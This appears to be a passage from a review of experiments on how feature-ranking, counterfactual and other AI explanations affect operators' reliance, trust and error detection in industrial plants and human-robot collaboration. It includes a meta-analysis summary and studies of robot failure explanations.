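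Participants predicted the app more accurately after training with counterfactuals than with plain statements, but no more accurately than with causal explanations. They were more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. The causal explanations named one decisive feature, so they resemble a ranking cut to its first entry, but the experiment did not include an actual ranking. Participants also found explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, easier to understand than explanations about continuous quantities. An operator might therefore learn more from "bearing temperature high instead of normal" than from "85 °C instead of 70 °C", although the exact figures are more useful for checking a sensor.

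The alcohol app was much easier to learn than the house-price model. It had half as many features and gave one of two answers, whereas the house-price model combined many decision trees and participants had to predict an amount of money. Most industrial models are closer to the house-price model.

Other comparisons of how well people understand a model also disagree. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature-based explanations improved understanding of a model that predicted reoffending, a familiar subject. Neither feature-based explanations nor counterfactuals had an effect when the model predicted types of forest. In 2023, Celar and Byrne used the alcohol task and found that people's own decisions were more accurate with counterfactuals than with causal explanations. Warren and colleagues had found no such advantage when people predicted the model's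 output, so the results for predictions and decisions again differ.

### Which tasks resemble an operator's work

The experiments cover three of the tasks for which an operator might use an explanation. The fourth, diagnosing a cause, is missing.

| Task | In the experiments | On shift |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an AI error | The AI was wrong in 36 to 63 per cent of cases, and people had a video or story to check | Errors may be rare, and the event may not have happened yet |
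| Choosing an adjustment | Each course changed one skill by a known amount | One setting can change several readings, often after a delay |
| Predicting the model | Participants could not see the output | The output is on the screen |
| Diagnosing a cause | No comparison tested this | The cause may be a worn part or a loose sensor that the model has no data on |

Error detection is the task that matters most for human oversight, and the therapists' work was somewhat like an inspector's. They were experienced, could examine the evidence themselves, and made a judgement before seeing the AI's score. Operators who receive an alarm, however, usually see the AI's conclusion first. The therapists rejected more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones, so a plant considering counterfactuals would need to know how much needless interventions cost.

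The internship task comes closest to choosing an adjustment, because the adviser, like an operator, knew about a constraint that was missing from the model. But a statistics course never lowered a student's geometry rating, whereas improving one reading in a plant can worsen another, as with the robot's spindle. This side effect matters both for operators who choose a setting from a ranking and for those who follow a counterfactual.

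Operators seldom need to predict the model's output during a shift because they can read the forecast. Being able to predict it is more useful for recognising in advance when the model is likely to fail, for example after a change of raw material. The house-price experiment gives little reason to expect operators to learn this from explanations alone, even after 40 cases with feedback.

The two explanations could complement each other in diagnosis. With the robot's loose vibration sensor, the ranking suggests which sensor to check, and the counterfactual shows how large an error would explain the stop. Therapists who had both kinds of explanation described a similar use. One said the counterfactuals gave "a second view", and another used them to settle doubts about an assessment.

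Professional experience could reduce the effect of either type of explanation. In a study by Yacoby and colleagues, cited by Upadhyay and colleagues, judges received counterfactuals with pretrial risk assessments of defendants. The judges first misunderstood the counterfactuals, then ignored them and relied on their own expertise. Most plant operators in the hidden-forecast test similarly set the ranking aside and read their usual sensors.

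## The case that explanations raise reliance without improving judgement

Explanations that experienced people ignore do little harm, so sceptics worry more about those that convince people. The software can compute a feature ranking or a counterfactual for any output, and the explanation looks just as orderly when the output is wrong. If the screwdriving robot stops because its vibration sensor has come loose, the feature ranking looks the same as it would after a real fault with the same readings.

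Checking a ranking takes time and knowledge, so a busy operator may react more to the presence of an explanation than to its content, and assume that a system that gives reasons is competent. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that explanations can also make people feel that the AI is responsible for the decision. It cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, who report that people think more carefully when they expect to justify their judgement. An operator who feels that the explanation on the screen already justifies the decision has less reason to look for mistakes.

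If this is true, operators who are given explanations follow more of the AI's correct outputs and also more of its incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses the standard that people should be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, which is stricter than agreement with the AI.

### From automation bias to AI explanations

Researchers studied over-reliance long before AI models came with explanations. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject back to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on the misuse and disuse of automation, and to experiments by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues around 2000 on two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by stopping a healthy pump. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not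 report it, such as a cracked part that the inspection camera did not flag.

Experiments have given mixed results on explanations, which were expected to help people spot bad reasons for a recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can increase acceptance even when the recommendation is incorrect. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong. It also cites work by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues in which under-reliance persisted despite explanations, so explanations do not always raise reliance.

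Professional experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who worked without them. When participants saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 66 per cent of these questions and the online participants on 76 per cent. When participants saw written reasoning, the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

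### Haag's meta-analysis

Individual experiments support both sides, so an average across many of them is useful. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. It includes only experiments that gave different people different kinds of support, showed the explanation during the task, and scored decisions as right or wrong. One analysis, with 4,589 participants, compares AI support with explanations to no support. The other, with 7,706 participants, compares AI support with explanations to AI support without them, which isolates the effect of the explanations.

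Each effect in the table is the difference in average accuracy between two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varies between individuals. All rows after the first compare AI support with explanations to AI support without them.

| Comparison | Effect | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
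| Feature rankings only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| Studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, explained AI would lead to about five more correct decisions per 100 than no support, but only about one more than AI support without explanations. Haag concludes that most of the gain comes from the AI's output, not the explanation.

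The results varied more than chance would produce. Haag reports an I², the share of variation between results that is not due to sampling error, of 86 per cent for the comparison with no support and 50 per cent for the comparison with AI-only support. Leaving out five unusual results reduced the second figure to 15 per cent and barely changed the average effect, which became 0.10. A few experimental conditions therefore account for most of the variation in what explanations add.

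Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains from explanations. A study is rated worse if, for example, the researchers do not describe how they assigned people to groups, or if they exclude many participants afterwards. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Haag infers that the true contribution of explanations is probably even smaller than 0.09. The differences between the risk groups are less certain than the overall trend, because few studies had a high risk, and the paper calls the effect in the "some concerns" group significant although its interval includes zero.

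The type of explanation made no significant difference. Only feature rankings had a significant effect of their own, but this does not show that they are better than counterfactuals, whose interval is wide enough to include both somewhat harmful and somewhat helpful effects. Haag plausibly suggests that what matters is how well an explanation fits the task, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

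Haag's results support the sceptics' claim that explanations add little to people's judgement. They cover only the share of right decisions, so they do not show whether explanations raise reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) examined reliance directly in an experiment. Participants made appropriate choices about the AI's advice in 61.8 per cent of cases when they saw only its overall advice, and in 63.9 per cent when they also saw explanations. With explanations and separate advice for each type of input, the figure was 66.9 per cent.

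Little of this improvement seems to come from better judgement. For every extra percentage point of right advice that participants followed, they overruled 0.88 points less of the wrong advice. If they had agreed with the AI more often regardless of the case, that loss would have been 1 point. The total still rose because the AI was right about three times as often as it was wrong, as the paper's figures imply. Participants with both additions followed roughly 10 percentage points more of the right advice and overruled 8 or 9 points less of the wrong advice.

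### Why more trust is not calibrated trust

Supporters of explanations often point to their effect on trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95 per cent interval 0.174 to 0.218), though it gives the figure as 0.194 elsewhere. Either figure means that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Results varied considerably between studies, with an I² of 78 per cent.

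Even a strong correlation between explanations and trust would not be evidence of calibration. Suppose operators use two forecasting models, one right 95 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. They rate their trust in both models at 50 out of 100 without explanations and 70 with them. Explanations and trust are strongly correlated, but the operators still trust the less accurate model as much as the other. To measure calibration, researchers would have to vary the system's reliability and check whether trust changes with it.

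Atf and Lewis's analysis does not compare trust with reliability. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis warn that users may trust an unreliable system, and recommend that designers concentrate on making the system trustworthy.

### Changing a right answer to a wrong one

Matschak and colleagues tested whether explanations lead people to switch from right decisions to wrong ones. In their online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They made an initial judgement, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their minds. The recommendation came with a SHAP ranking for 102 of the participants. The model was 98 per cent accurate in ordinary tests, but the researchers altered some car data so that the model was right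 in only half the cases shown. Participants never learned whether they had been right.

On average, each participant changed a right answer to a wrong one 0.995 times and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. Across both groups, the AI's advice therefore reduced the number of right decisions by about 0.4 out of twelve per person.

After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how far it was responsible for the result. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how strongly these ratings were linked to harmful changes of mind. People who found the AI transparent made fewer harmful changes if they gave it the same ratings for competence and responsibility (a coefficient of −0.255). But they also tended to consider the AI more competent and more responsible, and both of these ratings went with more harmful changes:

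- through competence: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211
- through responsibility: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217

The three figures add up to 0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful changes overall. They also made more helpful changes, with an almost identical total of 0.174. They changed their minds more often in both directions, much as the sceptics would expect.

The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of the explanations themselves. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but not the transparency ratings. The explanations raised those ratings only slightly, with a coefficient of 0.192. Multiplying this by 0.173 gives an effect on harmful changes of about 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful changes was 0.105, which is not statistically significant with 200 people.

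Participants rated the AI after the task, so some may have called it competent to justify having followed it. The links are therefore consistent with the proposed mechanism but do not prove it. The AI was also right half the time, which makes indiscriminate agreement look worse than it would with most industrial models.

### Telling users about a model's limitations

If explanations make an AI look too competent, an obvious response is to tell people where it fails. Ventura and colleagues tried this with 418 lay users in the United Kingdom. Each participant viewed 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. Beforehand, one group received only basic information, while three others also saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The limitation group saw both types of example and also learned that slightly rotating,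 blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

Participants who learned about the limitations trusted the individual predictions more than those with only basic information, with scores of about 73 and 67 out of 100. They also estimated the AI's accuracy about 6 points higher. Perhaps the warning made the system seem honest, or the extra information made it seem familiar. Trust differed by only about 2 points between the warned group and the group that saw both types of example but no warning, which is the best comparison for testing the warning's effect, and the difference was not significant.

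The researchers also measured how far the ratings were from the AI's actual performance. They report that disclosing limitations affected this distance for ratings of individual cases, but only with some measures of performance. Disclosure did not affect the distance for a questionnaire about the system as a whole. Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

Every group saw the same kind of explanation, and participants rated the predictions without making a diagnosis, so the study cannot show whether a warning would stop people from following a wrong output. It does suggest that a plant should test its operator training before assuming that a page of known weaknesses will make operators more cautious.

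### Outputs that people can check

Defenders reply that explanations work in some tasks, but that averages across tasks hide this. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. This fits the Siemens experiment, in which workers could quickly check the spot the heatmap marked.

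Haag's analysis does not rule out this reply, because it did not separate tasks by how easily people could check the output. It also excluded experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations, a common design in inspection research. But most of the remaining results agreed once Haag had removed five unusual ones, so large benefits are probably confined to a few situations. A supplier who promises such a benefit should be able to say what evidence the operator will check and how long the check takes.

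### Showing uncertainty

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the system and its reliability, and those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves. Uncertainty displays belong to the first group. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises research on language models in which conveying uncertainty reduced reliance. Less reliance is an improvement only if the outputs people stop following are mainly wrong.

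*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) tested a visual display of uncertainty with 196 people. Participants imagined choosing between models that recognise handwritten numbers. All saw accuracy figures, and 100 also saw a map of the data, with example images, that marked where each model was certain. People with the map trusted the more certain model more. Newen and colleagues interpret this as support for calibration, but the two models had the same accuracy figures, and an overconfident model would also look certain.

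Compared with accuracy figures alone, the map did not increase participants' satisfaction with the explanation or their trust in it. Participants tended to mistrust the map slightly more (p = 0.07), and some found its background colours confusing. In a separate comparison of two models, accuracy figures were also enough for participants to prefer the better one. The study collected ratings but no decisions about individual outputs, so it does not show whether either display reduces over-reliance.

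An AI system can also give no advice when its model is uncertain. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) argues that this saves people who consider themselves experts the effort of repeatedly deciding whether to trust the AI, which should make them more willing to accept the advice it does give. In a control room, the screen would have to distinguish "no forecast" from "no fault expected", or operators could take a missing forecast as a sign that nothing is wrong.

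### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept an output, for example by asking for their own judgement first. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such designs reduced over-reliance. According to *AI Watchdog*, they do so more reliably than explanations when people make single decisions. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Participants in the car experiment had also judged first, and still changed right answers to wrong ones.

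A stricter design hides the AI's answers so that people cannot copy its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analysed 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 46 of which it had answered correctly. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, they became more accurate on the questions it had got right, but not on the others. When people answered parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, this one-sided pattern did not appear. But they also lost the AI's help on the questions it had got right, where they scored 25 percentage points lower than people who saw its two answers.

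*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which users often found the designs that most reduced over-reliance frustrating, complex or cumbersome. It adds that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance and trust. Operators who find a step pointless may click through it without thinking, so that it only slows them down.

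The time the design takes depends on how many decisions it covers. The inspection line handles a part every ten seconds, or 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, and the model rejects 144 of them. If recording a first verdict takes four seconds, asking for one on each reject would take about ten minutes per shift, while asking for one on every part would take more than three hours. A plant that asked only about rejects could add a random sample of passed parts.

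This is harder with a pump alarm, because the alarm that brings the operator to the screen already contains the AI's answer. The system could ask what the operator sees in the trend curves before showing the explanation. If the operator has only 15 minutes to act, that question has to be short.

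## Experiments on explanations in human-robot collaboration

A worker beside a moving robot may have two seconds to take in an explanation, while an operator with 15 minutes to deal with a pump alarm has time to read one. In human-robot collaboration, researchers have mostly tested short sentences that the robot speaks or a screen displays, for example that an object is too heavy to lift. Of the experiments described here, only one, with a simulated rescue robot, tested counterfactual explanations, and none tested a feature ranking.

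Some researchers think workers need control over the robot and timely information about its movements more than they need reasons for those movements. A worker who learns in time that the arm will swing left can step aside without knowing why. If the worker can also hold the arm back, a mistake by the robot may not cause a collision. A reason given after the movement comes too late to help the worker avoid the arm or stop it. Supporters of explanations reply that people who understand a robot can predict what it will do and help it when it fails.

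### A robot that asks before it comes closer

*Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) describes an experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg that compared giving people control with giving them reasons. The 20 participants were aged 23 to 70 and were mostly office staff, researchers and students. Each sat at a small table inside a "comfort zone" marked with red tape about a metre away, and was told that no robot should cross the tape. While the participant solved a dot-to-dot puzzle, Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, approached to scan the sheet, which required moving half a metre into the zone. An experimenter controlled the robot's actions.

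Each participant experienced four versions in varying order. In two, the robot asked whether it could cross the line, and in the other two it crossed without asking. One version of each kind also explained that the robot had to come closer to collect information it needed for its next task. After each version, participants rated their trust using six statements, such as one about whether the robot was predictable.

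Trust was significantly higher when the robot asked (p < 0.001). Giving a reason made no significant difference (p = 0.49), whether or not the robot had asked. With only 20 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of reasons.

When the robot crossed without asking, it gave its reason only afterwards. One participant said that the reason should come before the crossing or not at all. But late timing cannot account for the whole result, because when the robot asked for permission, it gave the reason before crossing, and trust was still no higher than with the question alone.

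Welzel and colleagues did not test a robot that announces its approach, gives a reason and then crosses without permission, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of deciding from the benefit of being warned. The participant who wanted the reason earlier thought that such a robot could also gain trust. Asking permission was also polite and followed a rule that participants had just been taught. Some described the robot that crossed uninvited as "sassy" or threatening, although its wording had barely changed.

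These circumstances make it hard to apply the result to a factory, where workers expect the robot to enter the shared area. Two participants who already knew Pepper said asking made no difference to their trust. But participants thought a larger or heavier robot would have been more frightening, so control might matter more beside an industrial arm. The experiment measured only stated trust, and nobody had to stop the robot or notice a mistake. Welzel and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people who gave feedback to an automated system considered it less accurate, so involving people does not always raise trust.

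Asking the worker's permission for every movement would be impractical in production. An arm that enters the shared area every 20 seconds would make 180 requests an hour, and the worker would soon approve them without looking. Requests make more sense for unusual movements, such as reaching past the worker to pick up a dropped part.

### Explanations while the work is under way

An explanation can help a person anticipate a robot during joint work, but reading it takes attention away from the task. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues measured both effects in the computer game Minecraft, where a person and a simulated robot worked together on a house. The robot gathered materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build.

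The robot used one small decision tree to infer what the person was doing and another to choose its next action. Participants saw either no explanation, a short phrase with the trees' current result, or the trees with the active branches highlighted. A person can trace a tree to find which input would make the robot act differently, but the display did not include counterfactuals or feature rankings.

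In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each version. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the game and asked questions to test situation awareness, which is the ability to notice what is present, understand what it means, and predict what will happen next. The explanations did not help participants notice more, probably because they could already see both players' views. The phrase and the trees improved people's understanding of the robot's decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions.

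In the second experiment, the researchers timed 30 people aged 18 to 23 as they built the house with the robot. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The researchers divided them into 13 "novices" and 17 "experts" by how fast they had built the same house alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the trees. Experts took longer with explanations than without. They also took longer when the screen showed the robot's inference about their actions as well as its choice of what to do next.

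Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate the robot, so reading the explanation hindered them more than it helped. This is plausible, but the researchers separated experts from other participants only after seeing two clusters in the building times, and both groups were small. Expertise in Minecraft also differs from experience operating machines.

Participants rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, although the trees did not make either group faster. A plant that chose its display based on questionnaire ratings could therefore pick one that slows its most skilled workers.

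Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026), in *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, also found that results depended on the task, using a real industrial cobot (collaborative robot). Their 80 participants were engineering students, most with little experience of such robots. In one task, the person and the robot took turns adding wooden blocks to a tower. In the other, they used strings to guide a ball along a projected path, each controlling one direction of movement. The researchers compared no extra cues with spoken cues, on-screen signals, and both together. In the ball task, they also tested projecting information onto the workspace.

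Students built the tower fastest without extra cues, perhaps because they could see for themselves when the robot had placed its block. In the ball task, richer cues led to faster work, and projection gave the shortest times and the highest ratings for trust and comfort. Heart measurements also showed more arousal with projection, which Biton and colleagues interpret as productive engagement, though it could equally reflect effort. The paper does not give the completion times or effect sizes, so plant managers cannot judge from it whether the improvement would be worth the cost of a projector.

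The cues indicated when to act or which way to pull, but not why the robot behaved as it did. The study therefore supports the part of the control-and-timing view about timely information, but it does not compare such information with explanations.

*Exploratory user study on verbalization of explanations* (Kumar, Parmet and Edan, 2024) did include reasons. A robot helped people assemble gears and gave spoken explanations at a low, medium or high level, based on how much it said about what it was doing and how far it justified its actions. Among the measures of performance and people's experience of the interaction, only stated trust differed significantly, and only between the medium and low levels. Because the levels combined these two factors, the difference in trust cannot be attributed to the reasons alone.

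*Adaptive Explaianability for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* (2025), a summary from the Austrian research centre Pro²Future, describes interviews with and observations of people working with a cobot that sometimes paused, delivered the wrong part or moved ambiguously. The workers wanted to know the robot's status and what to do next, and they preferred short text and light signals. The summary does not report whether such displays improved anyone's work, but the preference for brief explanations agrees with the Minecraft result, in which the short phrase helped novices and the full trees did not.

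### Counterfactuals in a simulated rescue

In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, Zhang (2022) tested whether explanations could restore people's feeling of control when a simulated search-and-rescue robot did not respond to their instructions immediately. In an earlier experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people had felt less in control during such delays.

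The explanations either described the effects of the person's instructions (consequential) or described an alternative (counterfactual). Zhang measured situation awareness by asking about the simulation, and measured the feeling of control with a questionnaire.

Explanations improved situation awareness overall, and in particular people's ability to predict what would happen next. They had no significant effect on how in control people felt. People with better situation awareness tended to feel more in control, but so did those who often played computer games, so the connection may partly reflect experience with this kind of task.

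This result supports one part of the control-and-timing view and counts against another. An explanation did not substitute for a robot that responds promptly, but it helped people anticipate what would happen next, which is what supporters of timely information want. This could be valuable to someone who sends a robot to another part of a plant and waits for the result, even if they feel no more in control.

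The thesis gives only limited support to counterfactuals. The measured gain in awareness came from both kinds of explanation together. Participants then compared the two kinds in a questionnaire and had a better impression of counterfactuals in most respects, partly because these gave more information and made the robot seem intelligent. As with the decision trees in Minecraft, this preference is not evidence that counterfactuals improve decisions.

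### When a robot fails

When a robot fails, a person often has to find out what went wrong and help it continue. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared explanations given after a failure with explanations given in advance. In an online study, 186 people watched videos of a Fetch mobile robot. The robot picked up a screw and put it in a caddy, a tray for gearbox parts, while an experimenter worked nearby and caused problems, for example by moving the screw bin.

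A behaviour tree, which arranges a task into goals, steps and actions, controlled the robot. In the basic version, the robot announced only that it could not complete its task. In the reactive version, it named the failed step and action after a failure, for example saying that it could not pick the screw because it could not detect it. In the proactive version, the robot checked the assumptions behind each action, such as whether the caddy was within reach. If a check failed, it named the problem before attempting the action.

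Each participant watched three videos, each with a different version and problem, then chose the cause of the failure from a list. The table shows the percentage who chose correctly.

| Problem | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24 | 38 | 63 |
| Screw bin moved | 59 | 57 | 73 |
| Caddy out of reach | 33 | 39 | 81 |

Average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.7 with the basic version, 4.1 with the reactive one and 4.5 with the proactive one. Of the 186 participants, 127 preferred the proactive version.

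This result may not be due to timing alone, because the proactive messages also contained more information. They named the underlying problem, while the reactive messages named only the action that had failed. When the bin was empty, 52 per cent of participants who received the reactive message concluded that it held screws the robot could not detect. A worker who believed this might clean the camera instead of refilling the bin. A reactive message that named the empty bin might have prevented this mistake just as well, but LeMasurier and colleagues did not test one.

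Content also affected the ratings of timing. Participants rated the timing of the reactive messages as more appropriate than that of the basic ones (4.4 compared with 3.8 out of 7), although both came at the same point. The study is therefore better evidence for naming the real cause than for naming it early. It measured diagnosis and self-reported trust, and participants did not have to repair anything.

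In a real workplace, the person also has to act on the diagnosis. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots*, designed an experiment in which people help a two-armed Baxter robot stock a shelf. Over four rounds, the robot handles 16 objects and fails with nine of them. Some do not fit its gripper, some are too heavy, and some belong on a shelf that it cannot reach. The person then has to put the object in the gripper or take it from the robot and shelve it. The design includes four levels of explanation:

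- The robot shakes its head and makes a movement that conveys the failure.
- It also states which action failed and asks for help.
- It adds the cause, for example that the object is too heavy for its arm.
- It also mentions the last action that succeeded and gives more detailed instructions for helping.

Some participants receive the same level of explanation throughout, while others start with the fullest explanation and receive less as the failures recur. This would test whether people need to hear the reason only once. A participant at Chalmers similarly said that someone who lived with the robot every day would want to be able to switch its explanations off.

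The paper describes the design of an experiment but reports no results. Khanna and colleagues planned to measure trust and observe whether people carried out the requested action, which comes closer to measuring intervention than most experiments do. However, the fullest explanation also contains the clearest instructions. If it worked best, the stated reason for the failure might not have helped, because a person can follow "place it in my gripper" without knowing why the robot failed. The design builds on an experiment by Das and colleagues, in which non-experts were best at identifying failures and solutions when the explanation included both the cause and the preceding actions.

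Another online experiment tested whether people could correct the robot's knowledge. Participants watched recordings of a robot arm assembling a nine-part test object. The robot lacked five of the 16 rules about the order of assembly, so it could block its own work and stop with some parts left over. Participants could ask why it had selected a part. They then taught it new rules, choosing each one from three suggestions, only one of which was correct.

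One group received an explanation that listed all the parts the robot considered possible at that point. The other group learned only that the robot had selected the part because its program instructed it to. With the list, 18 of 21 people taught the robot all the missing rules without adding a wrong one, compared with 9 of 21 without it. The list exposed the gap in the robot's knowledge because a rule had to be missing if it included a part that could not go in yet. This explanation was neither a ranking nor a counterfactual.

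The two groups did not differ significantly in stated trust or satisfaction, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the benefit. The researchers excluded 29 of the 71 original participants for reasons such as never asking for an explanation or answering the questionnaire too quickly. The result therefore applies to people who ask for explanations. Participants also read the explanations after the assembly had stopped, so they did not have to watch a moving arm at the same time.

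### Trust after a failure

An explanation may also affect how people feel about a robot that has just failed. *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures* (Glawe, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) tested this in virtual reality with 39 people, only three of whom worked in production. Participants pulled a lever to make a large cobot fetch a package from a shelf. In the mild failure, the cobot's gripper did not work, and in the severe one, the cobot knocked over another shelf. Half of the failures came with a screen describing what had happened and what to do next. After every failure, the participant had to climb a staircase and fetch the package.

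The table shows average trust and autonomy on a six-point scale. Autonomy here means the feeling of acting by one's own choice.

| Situation | Trust | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 4.04 | 4.34 |
| Mild failure, no information | 2.79 | 3.51 |
| Mild failure, with information | 2.93 | 3.71 |
| Severe failure, no information | 2.35 | 3.34 |
| Severe failure, with information | 2.76 | 3.64 |

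The information significantly raised ratings of both trust and autonomy. Averaged over the two failures, it restored about a fifth of the lost trust and about a quarter of the lost autonomy. This contradicts a strict version of the control-and-timing view, in which an explanation after the event is worthless. But a robot that worked properly raised the ratings much more than one that explained its failure.

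The screen showed both an explanation of the failure and instructions, so the instructions alone may have produced the benefit. It is also unclear whether higher trust was desirable, because the robot had failed in all four situations, and it is reasonable to trust a cobot less after it has knocked over a shelf. Glawe and colleagues did not measure whether participants got better at predicting when the robot would fail again, and participants had no chance to prevent the collision.

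Biton and colleagues also introduced failures into their two tasks. The robot sometimes stopped, made a harmless but unexpected movement, or gave late, incomplete or contradictory information about its status. In their preliminary results, stops mainly reduced the robot's perceived reliability, while unexpected movements reduced perceived safety and raised signs of stress the most. They also report that richer feedback helped trust recover. They recommend that robots explain their failures, but the experiment did not test this, because it varied the form of the cues and not whether they included a reason.

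The two findings about failures suggest different remedies. After a stop, a worker wants to know whether the robot will work again, and explaining the cause can help answer that. When a robot moves unexpectedly, the surprise frightens people, so showing its planned path would help more than apologizing later.

### How far control and timing matter more

The experiments support the control-and-timing view most strongly while a robot is moving. In the Chalmers experiment, asking a question raised trust, but giving a reason did not. Directions in the workspace made people faster in the ball task, and detailed explanations slowed the experts in Minecraft. None of these experiments required a worker to decide whether the robot was wrong.

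The view is much weaker once the robot has stopped. People diagnosed the Fetch robot's problems better when they learned the cause, and they corrected the assembly robot better when they saw which parts it treated as possible. In the test of CE-MRS, which explains plans for several robots, people also corrected more planning errors when they saw the robots' abilities. With control but without this information, these people could have made changes but would not have known what to change.

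Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different outcomes, so both results can be true. The Chalmers experiment measured trust, which may depend mostly on whether the robot respects a person's wishes. The assembly experiment measured people's ability to repair the robot's mistakes, which depends on what they know about the robot.

In the most recent studies, from 2025 and 2026, Welzel and colleagues and Glawe and colleagues measured ratings, and Biton and colleagues measured ratings, completion times and heart data. None of the three studies measured how often people correctly stopped a robot or correctly left it running. More trust could make a worker slower to stop a dangerous movement, much as explanations can make people follow an AI's wrong advice.

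### Before a task, during motion and after a stop

Operators can study a longer explanation before a task, when they don't have to watch a moving arm. The decision trees from the Minecraft experiment would suit this stage, because they helped people predict the robot but did not speed up the building. A plant could show new operators such trees during training and only a short status message during production. It would have to check whether operators remember the trees once they are no longer displayed, because the Minecraft experiment did not test this.

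Counterfactuals could also be useful at this stage, because they describe the conditions that would change the robot's behaviour. An operator could learn that the robot will stop if anyone comes closer than 1.5 metres, or that it would take another route if a pallet blocked the aisle. The dialogue software for safety controllers can already answer questions about such conditions from the robot's rules. A global feature ranking could show which readings most often cause stops, which would help a technician more than the person who loads the parts. Both suggestions are extrapolations, since the robot experiments tested neither kind of explanation in this role.

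The operator can also settle questions of control in advance, such as which movements need permission and who may change the speed. Glawe and colleagues cite a survey of 530 manual workers by Kaur and colleagues, in which cobots that helped only when needed best preserved workers' autonomy. Autonomy was lowest with cobots that always or never helped.

An explanation given while a robot is moving has to be very short. The robot at Chalmers used 26 words to explain why it had crossed the line, which takes about ten seconds to say. A worker in the arm's path may have to move long before it finishes. A light, a word or a projected path is more suitable, and should come before the movement starts. A ranking of sensor readings or a counterfactual would make the worker look away from the arm and think about the model.

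Workers seem to benefit more from knowing the robot's plans than from seeing its predictions about their actions. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, also cited by Glawe and colleagues, pedestrians felt more in control when a delivery robot showed its own intended path than when it showed the path it expected them to take. The experts in Minecraft were also slower when the screen included the robot's inference about their actions.

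Feature rankings and counterfactuals are most likely to help after a stop, when the operator has time to look for a cause, as with the screwdriving robot's loose vibration sensor. The robot should first report which rule or assumption failed, because people in the Fetch experiment did much better when they knew this. It should also present the cause separately from the suggested action, so that an operator who doubts the cause does not carry out the action automatically.

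The evidence for using rankings here comes from process plants and inspection, not from work with robots. Operators at the German power plant valued a ranking for deciding where to send a colleague, a decision similar to choosing what to check on a stopped robot. But restarting a robot can injure someone, so an explanation that makes the stop look like a false alarm should not be enough to justify a restart. The operator still has to check that nobody is within reach of the arm.

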